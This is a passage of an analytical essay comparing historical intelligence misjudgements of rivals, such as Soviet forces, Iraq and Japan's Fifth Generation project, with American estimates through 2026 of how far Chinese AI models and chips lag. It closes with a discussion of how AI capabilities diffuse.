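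Secrecy makes such assumptions harder to challenge. An estimate of November 1961 relied on secret Soviet military journals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA. The estimate left out any reference to the journals, which allowed more officials to read it. It described the debates among Soviet generals well, but also suggested that "several hundred" intercontinental missiles would satisfy Soviet needs. By mid-1967 the Soviet Union had nearly 700 and was quickly adding more. Most readers could not have known that the account of the debates came from documents, while the missile figure was the analysts' own judgement.

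Departments can also block comparisons that might ease fears of a rival. In 1979 and 1980 Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, introduced rough calculations of what Soviet forces could accomplish in a war with the United States, which made those forces look less formidable. The military intelligence chiefs objected that only the Defense Department should compare American forces with foreign ones, and in the early 1980s the agencies agreed to omit such comparisons.

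The evidence about careers is more indirect. The CIA faced years of criticism for its low missile forecasts of the 1960s. In the early 1970s its analysts tended to underestimate the accuracy of Soviet missiles, but from 1977 to 1980 they overestimated it. Garthoff suggests this was perhaps partly overcompensation. The later figures implied that a Soviet first strike could destroy America's land-based missiles by 1980 or 1981. When the agencies corrected the figures, they moved that date to the early 1990s. But the analysts also had a technical reason for the overestimate, because Soviet missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978 had gone better than expected.

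Bregman, in an essay on governments and their scientific advisers, argues that Cold War officials could overestimate an enemy without being punished, and that today the incentives favour dismissing competitors because this flatters established industries. The 1960s forecasts fit poorly with the claim about the Cold War. Bregman does not compare what happened to analysts who overestimated rivals with what happened to those who underestimated them, which would be the obvious way to test both claims.

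### Iraq in 2003

A rival can also mislead analysts on purpose. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found neither an active nuclear programme nor stockpiles of other banned weapons.

Iraq's behaviour had made the mistake easier. It had misled international nuclear inspectors in the past, and it was not cooperating fully with them before the war. Bollfrass thinks its government was probably being deliberately vague about its weapons to deter Iran. Proving to the Americans that it had no weapons would also have proved it to the Iranians.

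Obstructing inspectors is weak evidence that a country is hiding weapons if an unarmed country would also have reason to do it. Suppose an analyst thinks Iraq is equally likely to be armed or unarmed. If an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90 per cent of the time, and an unarmed Iraq that wanted to frighten Iran would do so 80 per cent of the time, then obstruction should raise the probability that Iraq is armed from 50 per cent to only about 53. An analyst who assumes that an unarmed country would have no reason to obstruct inspectors will draw a much stronger conclusion.

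Iraq's concealment explains only part of the error. The nuclear judgement relied heavily on a shipment of aluminium tubes, which the agencies said were parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Bregman recounts that centrifuge specialists at Oak Ridge said the tubes had the wrong dimensions, wall thickness and alloy, and that they matched an artillery rocket Iraq had copied. The State Department's intelligence bureau also disagreed with the nuclear judgement. The dissents appeared only in boxes and footnotes in the estimate.

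Bregman goes further and says the main judgements were written to support a decision the government had already made. That claim about motive is harder to establish, because analysts who remembered Iraq's earlier deception and feared missing a second secret programme might have written much the same thing without any pressure. In either case, the people who knew most about centrifuges had less influence on the conclusion than people who knew less.

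### The Soviet cybernetics scare

Some American alarms came from believing the claims of a rival's enthusiasts. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, in 1948. Soviet newspapers at first attacked it as a false science. After Stalin's death, Soviet scientists adopted it and proposed a single national network of computer centres to plan and manage the whole economy. In 1961 the Communist Party included cybernetics in its programme, and the press began calling computers "machines of communism".

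Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes how the CIA set up a special branch to study the threat from Soviet cybernetics. On 15 October 1962 its head, John Ford, was warning Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the defence secretary's house when news arrived of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Five days later Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, wrote that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries run by computers that taught themselves. He concluded that "we are finished" if America continued to neglect cybernetics.

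The president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to convene a panel of experts. Its members were unimpressed. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought Soviet mathematical planning was no more than what American companies were already doing, and that nobody had worked out how to use the enormous amount of data the Soviet Union collected. Herbert Simon, an artificial intelligence researcher on the panel, later called the CIA's report "a fairy story".

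The panel stopped meeting after Kennedy's assassination, but the CIA's warnings continued. In 1964 its analysts reported that architects were drawing up plans for a national information centre in Moscow. In 1966 they identified 350 computer centres that might become part of a national network. But when Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant. The Moscow institute responsible for the proposed network had no building of its own. It received its first computer, a slow machine with little memory, in 1967 and installed it in a local high school. Its first network consisted of two computers. In 1968 there were nine computers in all of Lithuania.

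The analysts seem to have confused what Soviet scientists wanted with what their government had decided to pay for. The scientists had every reason to make their plans sound grand, since they were trying to win over sceptical officials, who eventually blocked the reform. Their published articles showed their ambition but were very weak evidence of Soviet capability, which the analysts could have judged better by counting machines.

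It is much less clear that the scare led the United States to fund anything. In 1963 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began spending generously on artificial intelligence and on computers that many people could use at once. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the programme, knew Wiesner and several members of the panel well. But Licklider had been advocating interactive computing since at least 1960 and justified it to the Pentagon as a way to improve military command. Baltic Worlds also finds that the association with communism made American cybernetics research harder to fund.

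The panel had something to gain from exaggerating. Simon recalled in his memoir that if its members had called the Soviet programme dangerous, American artificial intelligence research would have had all the money it could use for years. His account reflects well on him, but the panel's sceptical verdict supports it.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In the autumn of 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build a new kind of computer that could reason and work out what its user wanted. Americans had reason to take it seriously, because Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within about a decade. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading artificial intelligence researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan was about to take the lead in artificial intelligence too. Many computer scientists thought Feigenbaum was overreacting,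 but Congress was receptive to the warning.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used alarm about Japan. Robert Cooper, its director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted a large new programme of computer research. In September 1982 Kahn drafted a proposal that gave competition with Japan as the reason for the spending. Before the next version, Cooper and Kahn went to Japan to see the threat for themselves and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. The new version, in May 1983, named the Soviet Union instead.

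They left this out of the sales pitch. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, and he said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for it. In April 1983 a senior congressional aide complained to him that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year. Congress approved the programme, Strategic Computing, that December. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on it over the next ten years.

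American companies responded as well. Nineteen joined a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, when it opened in 1983, and it spent $300 million over eight years. European government delegations left a conference on the project believing that Japan had found a better way to organise industrial research, according to *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, an evaluation in the project's own archive. The European Commission then set up the ESPRIT research programme, and Britain set up Alvey. *Project START* also describes the American consortium and both European programmes as responses to Japan.

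The Japanese project achieved much less than its admirers had feared. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a New York Times report from June 1992, when the project was ending. The project had cost $400 million and missed many of its goals. The computer industry had moved in another direction, and the Japanese government was offering to give the software away, even to foreigners. The main benefit may have been the hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers the project trained.

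Strategic Computing missed its main goal too. Roland and Shiman conclude that it never produced the promised machine intelligence, though it had some remarkable technical successes. The alarm therefore led to funding for some useful research, and the program's supporters could fairly say that $1 billion was a modest price for insurance against falling behind. But Congress would have needed an honest estimate to decide how much to spend. Cooper and Kahn were well placed to provide one, but doing so could have lost them funding.

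Japan was one of several reasons for the programme. Kahn wanted to restore funding that the field had lost in the 1970s, and Cooper wanted to get university research into industry and weapons. Both might have found another argument, as the second draft's switch to the Soviet Union suggests, so it is difficult to say how much of the $1 billion was due to the Japanese scare.

### Team B

If insiders have reasons to protect an estimate, an obvious remedy is to ask outsiders to check it. In 1976 the United States tried this with its estimates of Soviet forces. Critics on the president's intelligence advisory board thought the CIA was too complacent, with some justification after the low missile forecasts of the 1960s. They proposed that an outside group more sceptical of Soviet aims should write its own estimate from the same secret information. One CIA director refused, but his successor, George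 H. W. Bush, agreed. The historian Richard Pipes led the group, which became known as Team B.

Its report accused the agencies of underrating Soviet capabilities and ambitions. Garthoff compares its claims with what happened.

| Team B's claim in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235 |
| It would field a mobile system for shooting down missiles | It did not |
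| The CIA was wrong to expect only a small force of SS-16 mobile missiles | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| Economic limits would not restrain Soviet strategic forces in the foreseeable future | Soviet leaders had just cut the growth of military spending, and kept it low for nine years |
| Within ten years Soviet leaders might expect enough military superiority to challenge the West directly | Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament |

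The agencies had found no evidence that the Soviet Union could track submarines without using sound. Team B took this as a warning sign, because a successful programme would be secret. Failed searches therefore couldn't disprove the fear, just as they couldn't disprove the Soviet belief in a secret American biological weapons programme.

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He had worked on such estimates and strongly disliked the group's politics, but the bomber and missile counts do not depend on his opinions. The agencies that Team B attacked for complacency then erred in the other direction, and in every year from 1978 to 1985 even their lowest forecasts of Soviet warheads were too high. Garthoff attributes these overestimates to the agencies' own methods and evidence, and thinks Team B had little direct effect on them. Team B's conclusions quickly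 leaked to the press, where they may have had more influence.

Stephen Rosen, a Harvard political scientist, defended the exercise when he discussed Garthoff's account. He accepted that some of Team B's projections were wrong but thought analysts had benefited from facing ideas they disliked. In his view, this made them recognise that Soviet leaders thought differently about nuclear war and believed superiority was "worth spending a lot of money" on. His point about mirror-imaging is reasonable, since the low forecasts of the 1960s came from assuming that the Soviet Union wanted only what Americans thought it needed. Rosen also suggested leaving the final judgement to younger scholars, because most of the experts had taken part in the original arguments.

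Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia, supported the principle but not the way the exercise ended. He thought its purpose should have been to bring out each side's unspoken biases and make them compete openly, but it finished before the two sides had properly confronted each other. The choice of members was also a problem, because everyone knew in advance which way the group would lean, so its disagreement with the CIA was little evidence of which was right.

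Wiesner's cybernetics panel was also made up of outsiders, and it reached the right answer. Its members were experts in the technology, and their financial interests favored the opposite conclusion. One success and one failure cannot show which features of a panel matter most. A fairer test of the idea would have given the same files to a second group that expected Soviet weakness and asked all three teams for checkable numbers and dates.

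## How well have American labs and officials judged Chinese AI?

Estimates of Chinese AI are easier to check than Team B's claims about Soviet weapons, because anyone can test the many models that Chinese companies release. Since 2024, American companies and officials have been fairly accurate about how many months ahead they were, but worse at guessing who would catch up. Commentators have swung between dismissing China and announcing that it had drawn level.

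### How to measure a lag between models

Analysts can measure a lag by picking a test, finding the leader's first model that scored at least as well as the rival's, and counting the days between that model's release and the rival's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a combined index designed for comparing models released at different times.

On 4 November 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 64 days earlier. Raschka measured the lag from 3 December instead, when Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and got 93 days, although neither model had changed. A lag counted this way grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better, and then it drops, so someone who measures on launch day will find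 a smaller lag than someone who measures a month later.

The lag also depends on which launch date is used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October. Counting from that date, the lag was only 52 days.

The gap between open-weight and closed models doesn't exactly measure how far China is behind, because American open-weight models lag too. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the closed models when it came out in December, so on this measure American open-weight developers trail Chinese ones by about three months.

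Some comparisons measure the gap in scores instead of time. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, as MeriTalk reported. Converting that lead into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising.

### Forecasts before DeepSeek

The early mistakes were mostly overestimates. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) described the common view that China was close to leading the world in AI, which Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, thought exaggerated. An article in *China Leadership Monitor* makes the same criticism of a 2020 report in which Graham Allison of Harvard and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, emphasised China's growing strength in research.

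Ding (2023) objected that research is only part of a country's capability. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding told a Senate committee that analysts should also look at how well a country spreads new technology through its economy. By that standard, China was far from a science and technology superpower.

By May 2023, judgments of Chinese AI had become part of the argument over regulation. That month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned senators that regulation might slow American industry and let China or someone else get ahead. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and depended heavily on American research. Chinese developers also faced much stricter rules. They argued that China did not appear "poised to surge ahead", so the United States could regulate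 without falling behind.

They were right that China would not take the lead, but their description of Chinese models as lagging and dependent soon went out of date. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared models by their average score on four tests, setting the best result of each period to 100. In December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, released about seven months earlier, scored 95.5.

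### DeepSeek in January 2025

A month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, the previous September. DeepSeek had said that its models cost a small fraction of what American ones did. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell nearly 17 per cent, according to The Cipher Brief. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) reported that the release had shaken a consensus that the United States had a strong lead.

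Yet some officials had already heard a good estimate of OpenAI's lead. Katrina Mulligan, who worked on OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, told a conference in June 2025 that her team had briefed senior officials before o1-preview came out and told them OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competition. On Raschka's index, R1 was 130 days behind when it appeared, a little over four months. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Mulligan as saying that OpenAI had not expected a Chinese lab to be the first to catch up.

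Mulligan gave this account afterward, so hindsight may have influenced it. If she is right, the officials' surprise had little to do with the number. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at the Hoover Institution, said the government had been caught by surprise and called the episode a near miss.

Specialists had less excuse. Charles Ferguson, a technology investor, wrote in the Taipei Times that China's progress was well known to AI researchers and even to interested members of the public. Chinese developers had published papers, released software and talked to American journalists. Ferguson was writing with hindsight, but he cites a New York Times headline from July 2024, "China Is Closing the AI Gap with the United States". Anyone could have consulted this material, as Peierls did with German physics journals during the war. The Chinese publications were even better evidence than those journals,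 because outsiders could run the models they described.

Some commentators then went too far the other way and spoke of a "Sputnik moment". A few months later, Fist told a House committee that the comparison was misleading, because DeepSeek's best work was comparable to American models from mid-2024 and about eight months behind the state of the art. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News in January that the American lead was between three and six months. He used the same method as Raschka, reasoning that R1 was about as good as a model OpenAI had released four months earlier.

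*How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 tests, finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and grew afterwards. Anyone who expected the trend of January 2025 to continue overestimated Chinese developers. Investors' fears for Nvidia also look exaggerated now, since it was the world's most valuable company by July 2026.

Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, went further in May 2025, when he said he assumed that China's best models were "behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). The assumption had some basis, since American companies keep some of their best models private. But no model that a Chinese company released could refute it. Team B's fear of a secret way to track submarines had the same problem.

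### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot had already caused one scare in November 2025, when its K2 Thinking model beat OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests. The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) described the argument that followed. But Duncan recalled in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that by the next summer American companies again appeared to be comfortably ahead.

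Then Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026) quoted the head of Arena, which ranks AI models, who thought K3 might be the biggest release of the year. K3 came first in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites and apps that users see. Chip shares were already falling, and K3 seemed to make the fall worse. Fortune (2026) reported that the chipmaker TSMC fell by 7 per cent and Z.ai, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot, by almost 30 per cent. Investors also thought K3 would hurt other Chinese companies, so share prices are a poor measure of how people saw the American lead.

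Estimates of China's lag made within a few weeks of each other varied widely. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts were talking about "weeks". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had seen estimates of about four months, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁首次评价Kimi K3，还提到了中美模型差距* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg interview. On a podcast transcribed in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Sasha Baker, who runs national security policy at OpenAI, guessed around six months, and her counterpart at Anthropic, Tarun Chhabra, said six to nine. Raschka's figure for K3 at launch was 95 days.

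By that measure, claims that Moonshot was only weeks behind overestimated it, and Chhabra underestimated it, though he may have been counting models that Anthropic had not released. He also said Anthropic's view had stayed much the same as new Chinese models came out. That would be reasonable if American models had improved just as quickly, but an estimate that doesn't change deserves extra checking.

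Anthropic also has an interest in how large the American lead is thought to be. It wants the government to tighten controls on chip exports and stop distillation, and in its scenarios for 2028 these measures help determine whether China is far behind or nearly level. An estimated lead of six to nine months suits that argument because a lead of that size is worth protecting and could be lost, though Anthropic's interest doesn't make the estimate wrong.

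Opinion swung back after K3. Chinese companies released no flagship model for over two months, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new ones. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes people asking whether Chinese models were finished. Then K3.1 Pro arrived in late October and cut the gap between open and closed models on another index from 12 points to 3. After more American releases, it trailed by 11 or 12 points in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anyone who judged the trend from one of these dates would have got it wrong, because the gap nearly closed and then reopened in about six weeks.

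### The argument on LessWrong

LessWrong is an online forum about rational thinking where many people discuss the dangers of AI. In 2025 a member accused the forum of failing by its own standards. The member's post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, argues that prominent people there had systematically underestimated China's technical ability, how much it prioritised AI, and its capacity to advance under a controlling government. The member was even more troubled that hardly anyone had admitted these mistakes.

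The post quotes several predictions. Connor Leahy, a campaigner against the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. A forum user wrote that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete with the United States on AGI.

Many of the replies distinguished capability from intent. One commenter pointed out that a quoted remark by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed to be about what Chinese rulers would prefer, which was a narrow AI they could control. DeepSeek's success did not disprove this. Another commenter said the forum had mainly predicted that China would be short of computing power and that its government would value stability. This commenter thought that both predictions still held and that everyone had expected China to follow quickly behind.

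A writer criticised in the post replied that he had never denied China was racing towards AGI, only objected that a 793-page report by the congressional commission gave no evidence that it was. The poster asked what would change his mind, and the writer suggested a dramatic step, such as the government pooling large amounts of computing power in national projects. The poster dismissed this as quibbling and said China had obviously caught up, so the two never agreed on a question that events could settle. In testimony to a House committee in 2026, Chan also separated China's capabilities from its aims. He judged that Chinese models were several months or more behind, and that AGI was not the main goal of Chinese policymakers.

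Leahy replied that he had been describing 2023, when American companies were the only ones driving the race. He compared the criticism to blaming someone for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. This is a fair point about what he meant, but listeners in a discussion of future risks would naturally apply his remark to the next few years, and as a forecast it underestimated China. The claim that China lacked the resources to compete was also an underestimate, at least if competing means staying within a few months of the leader.

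The broader charge of systematic error is harder to support. The poster chose a handful of quotations after R1 came out and did not count the members who had been right or had said nothing. Several quotations were about motives or were too vague to score. One commenter recalled privately expecting some unknown Chinese laboratory to do something great soon, and admitted that this was awfully vague. The poster also overestimated China, writing that it was "now in the lead". Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) had put China three to six months behind the United States that May.

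### Chips and data centres

Computing power is harder to judge from a distance than a released model, and analysts have to work with satellite pictures and sales figures. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, used both to study a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They started with the cooling equipment on the roofs. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units show roughly how much power a building can use. They excluded one zone of the site because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. The four remaining buildings could support about 286 megawatts, and blurred fan blades in the pictures helped show that three of those buildings were running.

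Next they estimated which Huawei chips had been on sale four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 of the newer Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 0.76 times as much work as an H100, a standard Nvidia chip, so they put the site's total at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Two weeks later, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5 per cent. Given the uncertainty about Horinger alone, the share could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 per cent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 already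 has.

This comparison shows how much computing power each side can gather in one place. It is a weaker guide to national totals, since Horinger had used only about 11 per cent of Huawei's 910C chips by August. Chinese developers also have Nvidia chips, and the host of the podcast with Baker and Chhabra mentioned reports of smuggling and of computing rented in Malaysia. But the national gap is large too. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is one bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million exported Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could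 produce itself until at least 2028.

American officials seem to have guessed too low at least once. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which began shipping its 910C chips in bulk only in 2025, had sold 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026. Even if it sold a third of those in the first three months of 2026, that leaves about 600,000, three times Kessler's figure. The two figures may count different things, because Huawei could also sell chips assembled from stockpiled foreign parts, so Kessler may have been closer to right about what Chinese factories could make alone. The government may also have better figures that it keeps secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses that hope, but argues that Washington cannot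 know how China uses its computing power without requiring sellers to identify their customers.

Even an exact count of chips would be a poor guide to the lag between models. The American researcher Nathan Lambert was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more computing power their developers had, according to 4o4-ai's summary of his Interconnects post *My bets on open models, mid-2026*. CIA analysts made a similar mistake when they judged the Soviet bomb by the supply of uranium ore. In both cases the shortage was real, but the rival found ways to achieve more with what it had.

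### Which predictions held up?

People other than politicians and worried commentators also overestimated Chinese AI. In *Prediction*, Dborin used the time open models had taken to catch up with closed ones to forecast that a frontier open-source model would appear on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

| Who judged, and when | Judgement | About | What happened |
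|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional wisdom, 2019 | China is close to leading the world in AI | Capability | American models still led in December 2026: overestimate |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023 | China is not poised to surge ahead | Capability | Right about the lead, though China narrowed the gap |
| Leahy, 2023 | No appreciable risk from non-Western countries | Capability and intent | DeepSeek came close to the frontier within two years: underestimate |
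| OpenAI, 2024 | Four to six months ahead | Capability | R1 was 130 days behind: right, but OpenAI expected a different rival |
| Sacks, January 2025 | Three to six months ahead | Capability | Right |
| Kuiken, May 2025 | China's best models are hidden | Capability | Released models cannot settle it |
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | China is unlikely to sustainably surpass the United States by 2030 | Capability | Right so far |
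| Kessler, June 2025 | Huawei will make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | Capability | Estimated sales were several times higher: probably an underestimate |
| Some analysts, July 2026 | K3 is only weeks behind | Capability | 95 days: overestimate |
| Dborin, before December 2026 | A frontier open-source model on 3 December | Capability | The best was 93 days behind: overestimate |

The table includes only predictions that people remembered or published, so it cannot show how often Americans misjudge China or which mistake is more common. The two most accurate estimates put the lag at a few months, and both came from people who knew when OpenAI had released its own model. Sacks was also judging a model that had already come out, which is much easier than predicting one. Predictions for several years ahead were mostly about who would lead, and the sceptics have done better on that question.

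### Why late-2026 estimates range from three months to nine

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public tests with eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can train their models towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. Lambert likewise thinks closed models are more robust than open models with similar scores. The lag can also differ for particular skills, such as hacking.

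Combining many tests gives figures in between. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that open-weight models have averaged four months behind on Epoch AI's index since January 2026, and that a Mozilla report reached the same number. At a 2026 congressional hearing, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said the generally accepted figure was about seven months, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

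Unreleased models can make the true lag longer or shorter than the gap between public releases. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose Anthropic had a model at Kimi's level 60 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had K3.1 Pro for 20 days before releasing its weights. The true lag would be the 64 days between releases, plus 60, minus 20, or 104 days. An American who knew only about the American delay would calculate 124 days and underrate the rival. Staff at American laboratories are in this position, which may be one reason Chhabra's figure was higher than outsiders' estimates.

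People also disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. Chhabra thinks the American lead would be around 18 months without it. Baker agreed that distillation helps them, but said China's talented researchers would have very capable models without it. Her colleague Dean Ball acknowledged that distillation could not explain K3's performance, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

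The autumn of 2026 might have tested Chhabra's figure, because American companies strengthened their defences against distillation and the lag should have grown if Chinese progress depended on it. 佘 treats K3.1 Pro as proof that Chinese progress did not depend on distillation, and Moonshot credits its progress to original designs. But on 30 September OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the laboratories targeting GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. If distillation continued despite the defences, K3.1 Pro is weak evidence of what Moonshot could have done without American help.

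The highest figure is partly a forecast. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* in late November that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months because of export controls, immature domestic chips and the crackdown on distillation. Raschka's three-month estimate covers models that people could already use, so both could turn out to be right. Neither figure measures whether a developer has enough chips to serve its customers. Chhabra said that Moonshot and Z.ai were already struggling to meet demand in the weeks after their summer releases.

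### How Chinese developers judge the gap

Chinese developers have often assessed Chinese AI more cautiously than the Americans who worry about it. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model said that closed models were improving faster than open ones and that the gap seemed to be widening. The next month, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were playing down suggestions that they would soon overtake the United States. When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, it put its models three to six months behind the best American ones, while Epoch AI estimated a gap closer to seven months, according to The Cipher Brief.

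DeepSeek had little to gain commercially from telling customers that its rivals were pulling away, which makes the V3.2 statement more believable. But the statement compared open models with closed ones, not China with America. It was also too pessimistic about 2026, when K3 launched 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro 64 days behind, both closer than R1 had been. DeepSeek's researchers were Chinese and knew the obstacles at first hand, but they still underestimated what another Chinese laboratory would do seven months later.

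Chinese companies that sell AI models and chips have been more confident. Moonshot said that K3 was better overall than every competitor except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and reported that K3.1 Pro roughly matched the best American models in its own tests. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome American restrictions and that Chinese models rivalled American ones. But SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware.

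## How fast do AI capabilities spread compared with what their makers expect?

A company that reaches a new capability first has to guess how soon others will match it. If the capability is dangerous, that guess affects whether the company restricts access for a while so that defenders can prepare. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Several people estimated how soon others would match the model, and by December there was enough evidence to check most of their estimates.

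### What speeds diffusion and what slows it

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others. Sometimes followers need little more than proof that the technology is possible. Heisenberg, for example, corrected the outlines of his bomb calculation within eight days of hearing about Hiroshima.

Publication helps rivals catch up by showing them which method worked. People who change employers take skills that no paper contains, and spies can steal designs. In AI, a thief could also take the finished model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from an American think tank, lists model weights among the high-value targets for espionage. Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model. As computing gets cheaper, smaller organisations can afford the same performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*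 reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

Tacit knowledge slows the spread of AI capabilities, because a laboratory can understand a published method and still fail if nobody there has learned to recognise when a training run is going wrong. It may also lack money, or the ability to coordinate hundreds of specialists and suppliers. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert guessed that running a model as large as Mythos Preview might take around 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to treat the figures as facts, but argued that far more people can download such a model than can afford to run it.

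### Bomb designers and stealth fighters

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, makes the best-known case for the importance of tacit knowledge. The American bomb designers they interviewed said they relied on judgement that took years to acquire. Computer programs only approximated a nuclear explosion, so designers had to know when to distrust them. They learned this by working beside experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results.

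MacKenzie and Spinardi also found that countries that built nuclear weapons after the United States generally took at least as long as the Manhattan Project, even though they knew a bomb would work and some had detailed information about the American design. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain still needed from January 1947 to October 1952 to build and test its own bomb. If the skill of building a bomb exists mainly in people, it can be lost when they die. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons might be partly "uninvented" if everyone stopped designing and testing them for a generation.

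The slow programmes are weaker evidence than the interviews, because each country also had to build reactors or enrichment plants, which would have taken years even with perfect knowledge. An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory also counts against the argument. Between 1964 and 1967, a few young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible bomb design from public sources. Nobody asked them to build it, though, and much of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind lies in turning a design into a working weapon.

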